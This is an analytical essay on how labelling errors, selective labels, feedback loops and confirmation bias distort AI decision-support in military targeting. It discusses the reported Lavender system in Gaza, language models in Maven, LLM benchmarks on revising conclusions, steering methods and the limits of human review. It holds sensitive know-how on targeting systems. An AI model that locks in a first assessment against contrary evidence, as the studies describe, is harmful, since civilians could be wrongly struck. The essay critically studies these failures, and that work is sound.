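Suppose analysts labelled 800 of 1,000 guarded warehouses as arms stores, when only 400 were. They had treated guards as a sign of weapons, but owners also guard food and medicine. A classifier trained on these labels will give a guarded warehouse a score of about 0.80. If the developers test it on other warehouses labelled by the same analysts, it will look well calibrated, and adding more of the analysts' labels to the training set will bring the score closer to 0.80. Somebody has to look inside some of the warehouses to discover that the right figure is 0.40.

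Random labelling errors do less harm. If the analysts had judged correctly but reversed one label in ten when entering them, the score would be 0.42, and a developer who knew the error rate could recover the 0.40.

Confirmation bias produces systematic error. If the labels come from people who give contrary reports too little weight, as the army analysts in the 1989 experiment did, a classifier trained on them will learn likelihood ratios that are too close to 1 for such reports.

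A pattern can also hold for most people but not for some groups. In a 2025 article for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Bruun and Bo, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily. If 60% of fighters and 10% of other residents use such cards, using one has a likelihood ratio of 6. But if 60% of migrant workers use them, the ratio for a migrant worker is 1, so the card is no evidence that the person is a fighter. Adding migrant workers to the training data helps only if the system also receives input that distinguishes them from other residents.

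### Outcomes known only after a strike

A force could train its system on what it later found at each site instead of on analysts' opinions, but it mostly investigates the sites it attacked. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. One of their examples was bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether the defendant would commit another crime.

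The problem is worst when the people choosing targets know something that isn't in the data. Suppose 200 warehouses look identical in a database. Officers learn from an informant that 50 of them probably hold weapons. They strike those 50 and find weapons in 45. Only five of the other 150 hold weapons, but nobody checks. A classifier trained on the strikes will estimate a 90% chance that a warehouse of this type holds weapons. The true figure is 25% for all 200 and about 3% for the 150 that were not struck. The classifier will still give each of those 150 a score of 0.90 and recommend striking them next.

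Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Lenient judges release a wider range of defendants, so researchers can use their cases to see how a stricter rule would have performed. The military equivalent would use the records of officers who approve the most strikes to test a more cautious rule, but it couldn't reveal anything about sites that even those officers rejected. Unlike a court, a force can also send a drone or a source to a random sample of the sites it left alone to learn what is there without attacking.

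The labels recorded after strikes can also be wrong. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, based on an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the Israeli army's Southern Command estimated in late 2024, without a list of names, that about 17,000 militants had died in Gaza. In May 2025, an intelligence database that tracked named individuals counted only about 8,900 militant deaths, including 1,570 people listed as "probably dead". An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

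The named database probably undercounts militants, because it leaves out those whom nobody could identify. The army also called the published figures incorrect, although its first statement had not disputed them. +972 Magazine does not report that anyone trained software on the larger count. If a developer used 17,000 such records as examples of militants and only 8,900 were right, 48% of the labels would be false.

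Even careful investigators sometimes make the opposite mistake and classify combatants as civilians. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) requires at least two independent sources before it lists someone as a journalist. In June 2026, it removed eight people killed in the war from its list because evidence had since established that they were combatants (CPJ, 2026). It began a full review after armed groups published obituaries that identified people on the list as their fighters. Developers who need labels within weeks will have to train on many unresolved cases.

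### When nominations steer collection

In the earlier example of two identical districts, a force divided its flights according to an old map with 80 targets in the east and 20 in the west. Now suppose the force adds every new sighting to the map and plans its next flights from the new totals. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this process for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

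One model of predictive policing is an urn with red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends a patrol to the district of that colour. If the patrol discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. A district with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which can record more crime.

When the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value, and only the starting numbers determine which values are likely. If the urn starts with 80 red balls and 20 black ones, the long-run share for red will usually lie between 72% and 87%. Sending more patrols does not make the share drift towards the correct 50%. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely.

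If the rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that with a crime rate of 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. The shift is slow, however, which matters in a war. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, its average path needs about 150,000 discoveries before the second district gets twice as many patrols as the first. When districts are nearly equal, a force is therefore more likely to suffer from an old map that persists than from runaway concentration. When one district's rate is double the other's, about 4,400 discoveries are enough to give it nine times as many patrols.

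The remedy is to give discoveries less weight in places that get more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to the first district, the police apply a filter that keeps each crime record from there with a probability of 10%, and each record from the other district with a probability of 90%. If both districts have a crime rate of 10%, a hundred patrols discover an average of nine crimes in the first and one in the second, and the filter keeps an average of 0.9 records from each. Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations based on two districts of Oakland, California, where estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of them. That district ended up with all the patrols when the filter was not used, but its share settled close to 56.7% when it was.

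Reports from residents also help, because they don't depend on where patrols go. If these reports count as much as patrols' discoveries, the formula for the Oakland districts gives a share of 60%, which is only slightly too high. But this assumes that people everywhere report crime at its true rate. A force that recruits informants mainly in the districts it suspects can't make that assumption. Neither the filter nor the reports help with a district that supplies no data.

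Surveillance of individuals can create the same loop. Suppose two neighbours each make 1% of their calls to a suspect. Intelligence officers have already nominated one as a possible target, so they record all 1,000 of that person's calls and find ten suspicious ones. They record only 50 of the other neighbour's calls and find one or none. A classifier that counts suspicious calls will rate the first neighbour as more dangerous, and the next training set will include that neighbour as a well-documented example. As with sightings per flight, using the share of recorded calls that are suspicious would remove most of the difference.

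### What is known about Lavender

If press reports are right, Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza, had several of these faults. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for the same ones in the rest of the population. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

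A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The officers also said that the army lowered the score needed for an attack on days when it ran short of targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists.

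The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes the central claim. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said the entries were not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

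The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk that Human Rights Watch (2024) describes. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or used the same technology, but hasn't established this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully assess the reported claims without access to the systems.

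According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the presentation used "positive unlabelled learning". The rest of this paragraph is inference from that reported design. Developers using this method start with a list of known members and a large unlabelled population. The program estimates how likely a person with certain characteristics is to be on the list. To convert this into the probability that the person is a member, the developers divide it by the share of all members that the list covers. An estimate of 0.3 becomes 0.6 if the list covers half the members, or 0.4 if it covers three quarters. The developers have to estimate that share, and the simple division works only if the known members are typical of all members.

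Human Rights Watch's claim that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too harsh on the method in general, which can work well when those conditions hold. The reporting suggests they didn't hold here. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and most of the people Lavender marked were junior. The known members were therefore probably unrepresentative of the people the army was looking for.

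The 90% figure also applied only to people above the threshold at the time of the check. If 90% of the first 10,000 people on a list are correctly identified, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000 of whom only 50% are, accuracy across the whole list falls to 70%, though the army's sample would still show 90%. The result also depends on what the checkers meant by affiliation. If they counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, as was reportedly done in the training data, they would have recorded those errors as correct identifications. The legal scholar Emelie Andersin argues in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, that widening the definition in this way undermines the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

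The intelligence database from 2025 listed 47,653 people as active militants, about 2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. At that base rate, 90% of alarms would be right only if an alarm were about 425 times as likely for a militant as for anyone else. The classifier in the first example had a ratio of 18, which would make 28% of its alarms right. If the army considered only adult men, about 575,000 people, the required ratio would fall to about 100. Detailed phone records might achieve that, so 90% is possible, but it is hard enough to reach that one check early in the war is not sufficient evidence for it.

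War can also change how well a characteristic distinguishes militants from civilians. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, described a "target machine" much like Lavender. He listed frequent changes of phone and address among the signs of a militant. It isn't known whether Lavender used these signs. If it did, they probably lost most of their value on 13 October 2023, when Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes. Suppose that 30% of militants and 3% of civilians moved in a normal period, so that moving was 10 times as common among militants. Once 90% of both groups have moved, moving no longer helps to tell them apart. A program that still uses the old ratio will raise the estimated probability of being a militant from 2% to 17% for almost every displaced person.

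### What the past can teach

Training on historical data can supply good likelihood ratios for physical objects. It is much less reliable for human conduct, and it can't supply the right prior for a future war.

Sensor error is the easiest thing to learn, because testers can point a camera at vehicles they have parked themselves and count its mistakes in rain, dust and darkness. Data on what objects look like also carries over well between wars if the enemy uses the same equipment. *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making* (Qalyoen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Ukraine has collected more than two million hours of drone footage since 2022 to train AI models. An archive of that size can show a tank in snow, in smoke and from most angles. But it contains fewer separate examples than its length suggests, because an hour of video of one parked tank is close to a single example.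 Someone also has to label the footage correctly.

Old records can also supply the yearly rates of change that an ageing rule for target records needs. But these rates apply to normal times, and a school may become a shelter or a military position within a day of an invasion.

Historical data cannot show how an enemy will behave in the future, and the enemy has good reason to make the data misleading. Fighters who learn that frequent phone changes attract attention can keep one phone or stop using phones. Historical data also cannot supply the base rate for the next war, meaning the share of fighters among the people examined, because it depends on how many people take up arms and on whom the army chooses to examine. If a force moves from screening suspects at a checkpoint to scoring a whole population, the base rate can immediately fall a hundredfold without any change in the enemy.

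Training also cannot establish the status of people whom nobody checked. A model can estimate their status from similar people who were checked, but this assumes that the unchecked people are like the checked ones, and more examples of checked people won't test that assumption. The laws of war require a presumption that unchecked people are civilians, and Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population reverses this presumption.

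### Retraining, simulated data and abstention

Retraining on recent data corrects for change if the new labels come from independent checks. If the labels come from people who accepted the system's recommendations, the system learns from its own earlier output as if someone had confirmed it. Just finding out whether a system has deteriorated takes few checks. Suppose 90% of its alarms used to be right, and investigators examine 30 new alarms chosen at random. If the accuracy is still 90%, they will find seven or more errors only about 3% of the time. If it has dropped to 70%, they will find that many about 84% of the time. An army that had time to check several hundred people once could have repeated a check of this size every few days.

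Simulated data can fill gaps in data on what objects look like. Developers can generate pictures of a rare missile launcher under nets or at dusk, and they know that every label is right. But a simulation of how militants behave contains whatever its designers assumed about militants. If they assume that militants change phones often, the classifier will learn this from simulated cases as readily as from real ones. Developers also choose how many targets to simulate, so the classifier's scores still need the base-rate correction.

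A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch objects that the training data left out, like the combine harvester that a classifier took for a tank. It measures how far an object is from anything in the training data. Suppose the data contain cars that average 4.5 m long and missile launchers that average 12 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. A 20 m timber lorry is eight standard deviations from the average launcher, so a detector with a limit of three would not classify it.

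Real detectors usually measure this distance in the classifier's internal summary of an image, so they can miss differences that the classifier never learned to represent. When unfamiliar objects are rare, most of a detector's rejections can also be wrong. If a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones, and one object in a hundred is unfamiliar, only about 16% of the objects it rejects will be unfamiliar.

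A more basic limitation is that the same recorded characteristics can come to mean something different. A displaced family with a new address and a borrowed phone may look exactly like a militant in the training data, so the detector will find nothing unusual about them. To notice the shift, the system would have to compare whole populations and detect that address changes had become 30 times as common since the order to leave. This comparison is easy to make, but it shows only that the old likelihood ratio is suspect, and somebody still has to work out the new one.

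Abstention means that the system gives no classification when its evidence is too weak. A system might recommend a target only above 91%, rule one out below 5%, and request more information in between. This protects people only if the probabilities are right for current conditions. The score of 0.95 from the balanced training set would pass the 91% test, while the corrected probability of 16% would lead to a request for more information. At least a random sample of the undecided cases also needs checking. Otherwise the next training set will contain only the easy cases, and the system will not improve on the rest.

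Bruun and Bo consider it nearly impossible to remove every bias from military AI. They recommend training data that represents the local population better, but warn that collecting it can mean more surveillance of civilians. For autonomous weapons, whose users may be unable to check an identification after launch, they would limit use to situations that don't depend on judging human activity, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. In those places a system depends mainly on what objects look like, which is what it learns best from historical data.

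## Language models that read reports and propose checks

Much of what an army knows about a site is in writing, such as informants' reports, transcripts of phone calls and notes attached to an old target record. Image classifiers can't use this material, but a large language model can. Such a model is a program trained first to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. At Minab, a language model could have connected the analyst's note with the outdated target record, but this would have helped only if the model had then changed its assessment.

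### Language models in targeting work

Maven, the American decision-support system, uses language models for two main purposes, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The models let staff question the system in ordinary language, and they look for patterns over time in the thousands of objects that image classifiers have marked. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. One of Palantir's tools works on documents that users upload. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an assistant received detections from drones and recommended next steps.

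A language model could be biased toward the first assumption about a target in any of these tasks. It may leave the one report that contradicts the assumption out of a summary, or put that report on the fourth page of a ranked list. When recommending next steps, it may suggest sending the drone back to the suspected arms store when looking at a similar building would be more informative.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, see room for wider use of decision-support software. Staff planning air strikes have mostly compiled lists of nominated targets in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters end up with different versions. The software could keep one current list, flag unusual enemy behaviour and suggest which threats to attack first. Some of this is a proposal, and they acknowledge that secrecy limits what they know about the systems in use.

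Maven's language functions originally ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS cites press reports that American forces used Claude through Maven in the war in Iran, and through another Palantir system in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. During 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Palantir's chief technology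 officer also described the replacement as complete (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, a model from xAI, much faster than either. These preferences don't show how well any of the models revises an assessment, because users notice speed at once, while a summary that omits a contrary report looks complete to them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that more than 100,000 people used Maven by September. These accounts don't show how many of them rely on the language models, or which targets the models helped to nominate.

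### Updating without an explicit rule

A language model has no setting comparable to the gain of a Kalman filter, which an engineer can look up. The model breaks a text into short pieces and uses billions of learned numbers to calculate a probability for each possible next piece. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No stored figure represents the chance that a site is military. If an analyst asks for one, the model writes an answer such as "about 80%" the same way it writes any other phrase, and that figure need not come from multiplying odds.

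When a new report comes in, the software usually adds it to the conversation, and the model processes the whole text again, including its own earlier answers. If the model wrote an hour ago that a warehouse was an arms store, that sentence is part of the input alongside the informants' reports. It may influence the next answer as if it were new evidence, much as a listening post's own estimate can come back to it through a network and be mistaken for confirmation.

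Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, describe a model's answer mathematically as a mixture over hidden "concepts", such as the assumption built into a question. In simplified form:

probability of an answer = sum over all concepts of (weight of the concept, given the text × probability of the answer, given the concept and the text)

The weights on concepts act somewhat like a prior, and a leading question shifts them. But Kim and Torr acknowledge that identifying individual concepts is generally implausible, so an engineer can't cap their weights like a stored probability. To find out how such a model revises its conclusions, researchers have to give it new facts and compare its answers with the correct ones.

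### Facts that defeat a conclusion

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built such a test in *DERELAB*. Their software generates conversations about invented things, because a model might answer a question about, say, flying penguins from memory, without any reasoning. A simplified conversation might begin with the rules that Kitylus are normally Atool and that Deraw is a Kitylu, and ask whether Deraw is Atool. The correct answer is "yes". Each later turn adds one fact, for instance that Deraw is an exception, and repeats the question. After every turn, a separate program works out from the rules whether the correct answer is now "yes", "no" or "unknown".

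Some puzzles use general rules that hold unless there is an exception, and they may include sources of different rank, with higher sources overriding lower ones. Others use inheritance, in which a property passes down a tree of categories unless something blocks it. Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models on 900 conversations with more than 18,000 questions. They ran one model, Qwen3-32B, with and without a mode in which it writes out its reasoning at length before answering.

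To measure confirmation bias, they selected the turns before which a model had answered "yes" and calculated

bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports the "yes" − accuracy when the new fact defeats it

A gap of 0 means the model handles both kinds of fact equally well. The last column of the table measures lock-in more directly by showing how often a model kept its initial answer even though the correct answer had changed.

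| Model | Gap, rules with exceptions | Gap, inheritance | Kept initial answer, rules with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.32 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 12% |
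| Qwen3-32B, reasoning at length | 0.01 | 0.07 | 3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −0.01 | 0.31 | 3% |

The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type. In one of the 17, Qwen3-32B reasoning at length on rules with exceptions, the gap was 0.008, which is too small to matter. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when a fact supported its "yes" and 3.5% of the time when a fact defeated it. This would not have been visible in its overall score, because it still correctly answered 64% of the "yes", "no" or "unknown" questions in the easier puzzles of this type.

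If all of GPT-5.1's wrong answers to defeating facts were another "yes", it gave that answer after 97% of supporting facts and 96.5% of defeating ones. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so an analyst who sees only the latest answer can learn almost nothing from another "yes" about which kind of fact has arrived.

The gap alone doesn't prove that confirmation bias is the cause. A supporting fact requires no change of answer, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 1. The five test conditions include no cases in which a model had answered "no" and a new fact should have changed its answer to "yes", so the researchers couldn't distinguish a preference for "yes" from a tendency to keep any earlier answer. The distinction matters less for a targeting system, because the answer stays the same either way.

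A large gap also doesn't always lead to lock-in. GPT-5-mini usually failed to change its answer on the turn when a defeating fact arrived, but it kept its initial answer throughout in only 2% of the cases where the correct answer changed. A late change may still not be good enough if somebody reads the answer before then.

### Recognising a contrary fact without acting on it

In the puzzles with exceptions, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models after each fact whether it strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but answered the main question correctly after only 20% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85% and 15%. The army analysts in the 1989 experiment showed a similar pattern.

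How often the models labelled facts correctly depended partly on the order of the questions. Models normally answered the main question first. When the researchers asked for the label first, four of the five models they report labelled defeating facts correctly much less often. The rate fell from 97% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80% to 41% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's bias gap also rose from 0.67 to 0.82, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had shown no gap on these puzzles, now had one of 0.26. The order of the questions makes no difference under Bayes' rule, but it affected these models, so a developer who has tested a model with one set of questions can't assume the result will hold for another.

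Reasoning at length almost removed Qwen3-32B's gap, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 0.67. With only these two examples, the experiment can't show what kind of reasoning helps. It also had no human participants, so it doesn't compare the models with people.

A model that rarely changes its answer has the advantage of ignoring irrelevant facts. In puzzles with branching categories, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Gemma-4-31B was equally steady on these puzzles, and its gap on rules with exceptions was only 0.09. A model therefore doesn't seem to need GPT-5.1's resistance to contrary facts in order to ignore irrelevant ones.

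### Choosing what to test

DERELAB supplies the facts, but an assistant that recommends the next drone flight has to choose which facts to look for. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Failing to Falsify*, using Wason's number task. A model sees three numbers that satisfy a hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they satisfy the rule. The numbers −9, 55 and −71, for example, fit "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", so the model has to test more triplets to find the right rule.

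The researchers counted a test as compatible if it fitted the model's current guess and incompatible if it didn't. Wason's participants who found the rule at their first attempt had proposed 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, while those who first announced a wrong rule had proposed 0.24. The eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice (with and without lengthy reasoning), had ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Their success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

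A compatible test can be useful when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, because a triplet that fits the guess can then get a "no" and refute it. The rules in this experiment were mostly broad, which favours incompatible tests. In targeting, either kind of check may be better, depending on which has the higher value of information.

Both experiments included Qwen3-32B. On the number task, reasoning at length raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but lowered its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models also had higher success rates and lower ratios when they reasoned at length. Reasoning at length therefore nearly removed Qwen3-32B's bias in reading evidence, but did not make it look for contrary evidence more often. The tasks differ and this is only one model, but the result suggests that reading evidence fairly and seeking it fairly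 are separate abilities that need separate tests.

At Minab, a model that interprets reports without bias might have dropped the label "naval base" after receiving a picture of the playground. If the same model had chosen its own checks, it might have checked whether the building was still standing and whether the Revolutionary Guard still used the base next door. Both answers would have been "yes" without revealing the school.

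### Instructions and further training

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in opposites," they told the model to choose a property of its last triplet and propose a new triplet with the opposite property. In "Dual goal," they asked it to find two rules at once, one for the triplets that fit and one for all the rest.

The paper reports that such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. These figures match the averages for the six models that reasoned at length. The other five averaged 19% without help, 25% with "think in opposites" and 13% with "dual goal". An instruction that helps one model can therefore make another perform worse, perhaps because keeping track of two rules is too much for a model that answers immediately.

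The improvement probably had other causes besides the increase in incompatible tests. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, succeeded 59% of the time with "think in opposites", up from 50%, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Most of the other reasoning models wrote more text per turn when given the instructions, which may have helped by itself.

An instruction also has to be given every time, so the researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They collected the tests that models had proposed when told to "think in opposites" and trained the models to propose similar ones without the instruction. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B found more of the hidden number rules. They also improved at the Blicket test, in which a model has to work out which objects switch on a machine, but did less well than models given the instruction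 directly for that task.

Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen3-8B solved 33% after up to five retries, while the fine-tuned version solved 60%. Qwen3-32B rose only from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. But in this experiment the researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong. Nobody can tell a targeting system before a strike that it is wrong, and a contrary report is much weaker evidence of an error.

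### Changing the calculation inside the model

Some researchers try to reduce bias while the model is running. As it processes a text, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run many pairs of prompts through it, one that encourages a bias and one that discourages it, and average the differences between the activations. This gives a direction, v, which they subtract from the activations, h, while the model writes its answer:

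adjusted h = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the correction. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method, called steering, to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and reduced the models' bias scores by 26–32%. It tested biases such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by the order of options, but not confirmation bias.

Even for the biases they tested, it isn't clear that the learned direction isolates the bias, because random directions also reduced it and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Steering Qwen strongly enough to reduce its judgement biases also lowered its performance on other tasks by 19 percentage points, although Llama lost almost nothing. Huang and colleagues also found that written debiasing instructions worked well against the tendency to choose the first option but made judgement biases slightly worse.

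Kim and Torr apply steering to something closer to confirmation bias, the tendency of a model to adopt the assumption in a question. For example, "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" invites a one-sided answer about the food additive. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests factual accuracy, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 64% with the original wording to 52% with a negative slant. The model answered only 30% of the questions correctly in every one of the three wordings tested.

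The correction a question needs depends on its wording, so Kim and Torr run seven versions of the model with different values of α and mix their next-word probabilities, giving more weight to the versions that suit the question's wording. This method, called MoLaCE, raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on negatively slanted questions to 79% and its success under all three wordings to 59%. The tests covered only three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3 Mini), and the method requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial models often don't have.

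A military system could handle some leading questions more simply. If an analyst types "What shows that this compound is a command post?", the software could also ask what the compound is used for and what suggests that it isn't a command post, and then show all three answers together. This would help the analyst see when the model's answers depend on the wording, though it wouldn't correct the model.

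Having several copies of a model debate may not correct a mistake, because the copies can share it. On TruthfulQA, debate among four copies of Mistral-7B lowered success under all three wordings from 30% to 12%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised success slightly, from 56% to 58%. Treating the copies' agreement as independent support repeats the error of counting one report several times. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, whose errors may be less alike, but the models can still reach the same wrong answer if they all read the same outdated target record.

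### From puzzles to intelligence reports

None of these four studies tested any version of Claude or Grok, and the newest OpenAI model they covered was GPT-5.1, in its standard mode. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, but capability predicts this failing poorly. GPT-5.1's gap on rules with exceptions was more than ten times that of Gemma-4-12B, a small model that anyone can download. Because models differ this much, a good result for Claude would have been little assurance about the models that replaced it in Maven, and a force that changes models needs to repeat the test.

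The puzzles are also simpler than intelligence work because their facts are certain and each one either settles the question or doesn't. Intelligence reports are uncertain, and a model should often change its estimate only partly in response. In the earlier example, two contrary reports should lower the probability that a site is military from 95% to 54%. A test that accepts only "military" or "civilian" would mark "military" as correct even if the model had stayed at 95%. Detecting this error requires stated probabilities, which measures such as the Martingale Score use.

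Experiments with invented words exclude a model's prior knowledge, which can strengthen or weaken confirmation bias. A model trained on a lot of text about Revolutionary Guard bases may start with a stronger assumption than a model reasoning about Kitylus, but it may also have learned that naval bases rarely have painted playgrounds. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Checks in the number task use no resources and always return a correct answer immediately, whereas a drone flight takes time, may produce a blurred picture, and may show a scene the enemy has staged. An assistant trained to propose opposites could waste many flights on unlikely explanations. Testers would have to limit the number of checks and score the final decision as well as the variety of the assistant's proposals.

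In a military system, other software also selects the reports the model receives. If that software searches the archive for "arms store" and the name of a warehouse, a baker's delivery records may never reach the model. Even a model with no bias gap would then confirm the assumption.

A developer could avoid relying on the model's own updating by using it only to read reports. The model would label each report as supporting or weakening each hypothesis, staff would set likelihood ratios for different kinds of report in advance, and an ordinary program would multiply the odds and track the sources. This looks promising because GPT-5-mini labelled defeating facts with 95% accuracy. But the model would have to label each report without first answering the main question, and most of the Gemma models and Qwen3-32B labelled defeating facts badly under that condition. If a model wrongly labels a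 contrary report as having no effect, the program leaves the odds of the first assumption unchanged.

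## What human review adds, and what it repeats

In a decision-support system, a person reviews the software's label before anyone attacks and can reject it if it is wrong. Armed forces often present this review as the main safeguard. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the Israeli military's position that trained people make its targeting decisions. The protection this gives depends on whether those people can learn information that the software didn't already use.

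### The nomination as a starting assumption

Suppose software rates a warehouse 90% likely to be an arms store and sends it to an officer for approval. If the software is well calibrated, the officer can reasonably start at 90%. But the question on the screen is whether this is an arms store, so the officer looks for things an arms store would have, and finds guards at the gate. The software had already counted the guards. If it started from odds of 3 to 1, and guards are three times as likely at an arms store as elsewhere, the guards raised the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. An officer who counts them again raises the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%, with no new evidence.

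A person can correct the software's mistakes by interpreting the same data better. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an identification system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer who watches the footage and sees no weapon can correct the error. Reviewers may also notice reasons not to attack that are unrelated to identification. Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can train a system on every factor that might bear on a decision to use lethal force.

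Interpreting the data better helps only if the data are accurate. If the image is years old, the reviewer needs different data for the review to count as new evidence about the target. Suppose 90% of nominations are right, and an officer with a new image approves 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. An approval is then 9.5 times as likely for a right nomination as for a wrong one, and it raises the probability that the nomination is right from 90% to 98.8%. A second officer sees only the record behind the nomination and approves whatever it supports, whether or not the nomination is right. That approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 90%, even though both officers' signatures look the same in the file.

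### Two reviewers and one record

Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of wrong nominations. Of 1,000 wrong ones, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer works from separate data and makes unrelated mistakes, they catch 90 of those 100, and ten get through, or 1% of the original 1,000. But if the first reviewer missed the 100 because the record was wrong, a second reviewer who reads the same record can miss all of them too, and 10% get through.

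Most real cases fall in between. In the table's middle column, half of the first reviewer's misses come from the record, and the other half are lapses of attention that differ from person to person.

| Reviewers | Errors missed, separate data | Half of misses from a shared record | All misses from a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

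In the middle column, a third reviewer catches almost none of the remaining errors, while one new photograph could expose many of them. Extra reviewers can also reject more correct nominations. If two reviewers can each veto an attack, and each independently rejects 5% of correct nominations, together they reject nearly 10%.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes even when they have separate data. They may have had the same training, or the second may see the first one's approval and assume the checking is already done. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to have a similar effect, because staff may check less themselves if they think the system "already cross-checks everything".

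Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out a legal duty to verify targets. According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, debate about this duty has concentrated on the people who operate decision-support systems, particularly their time, knowledge and biases. These all matter, but even an unhurried and unbiased reviewer will approve a wrong nomination if nothing in the record contradicts it.

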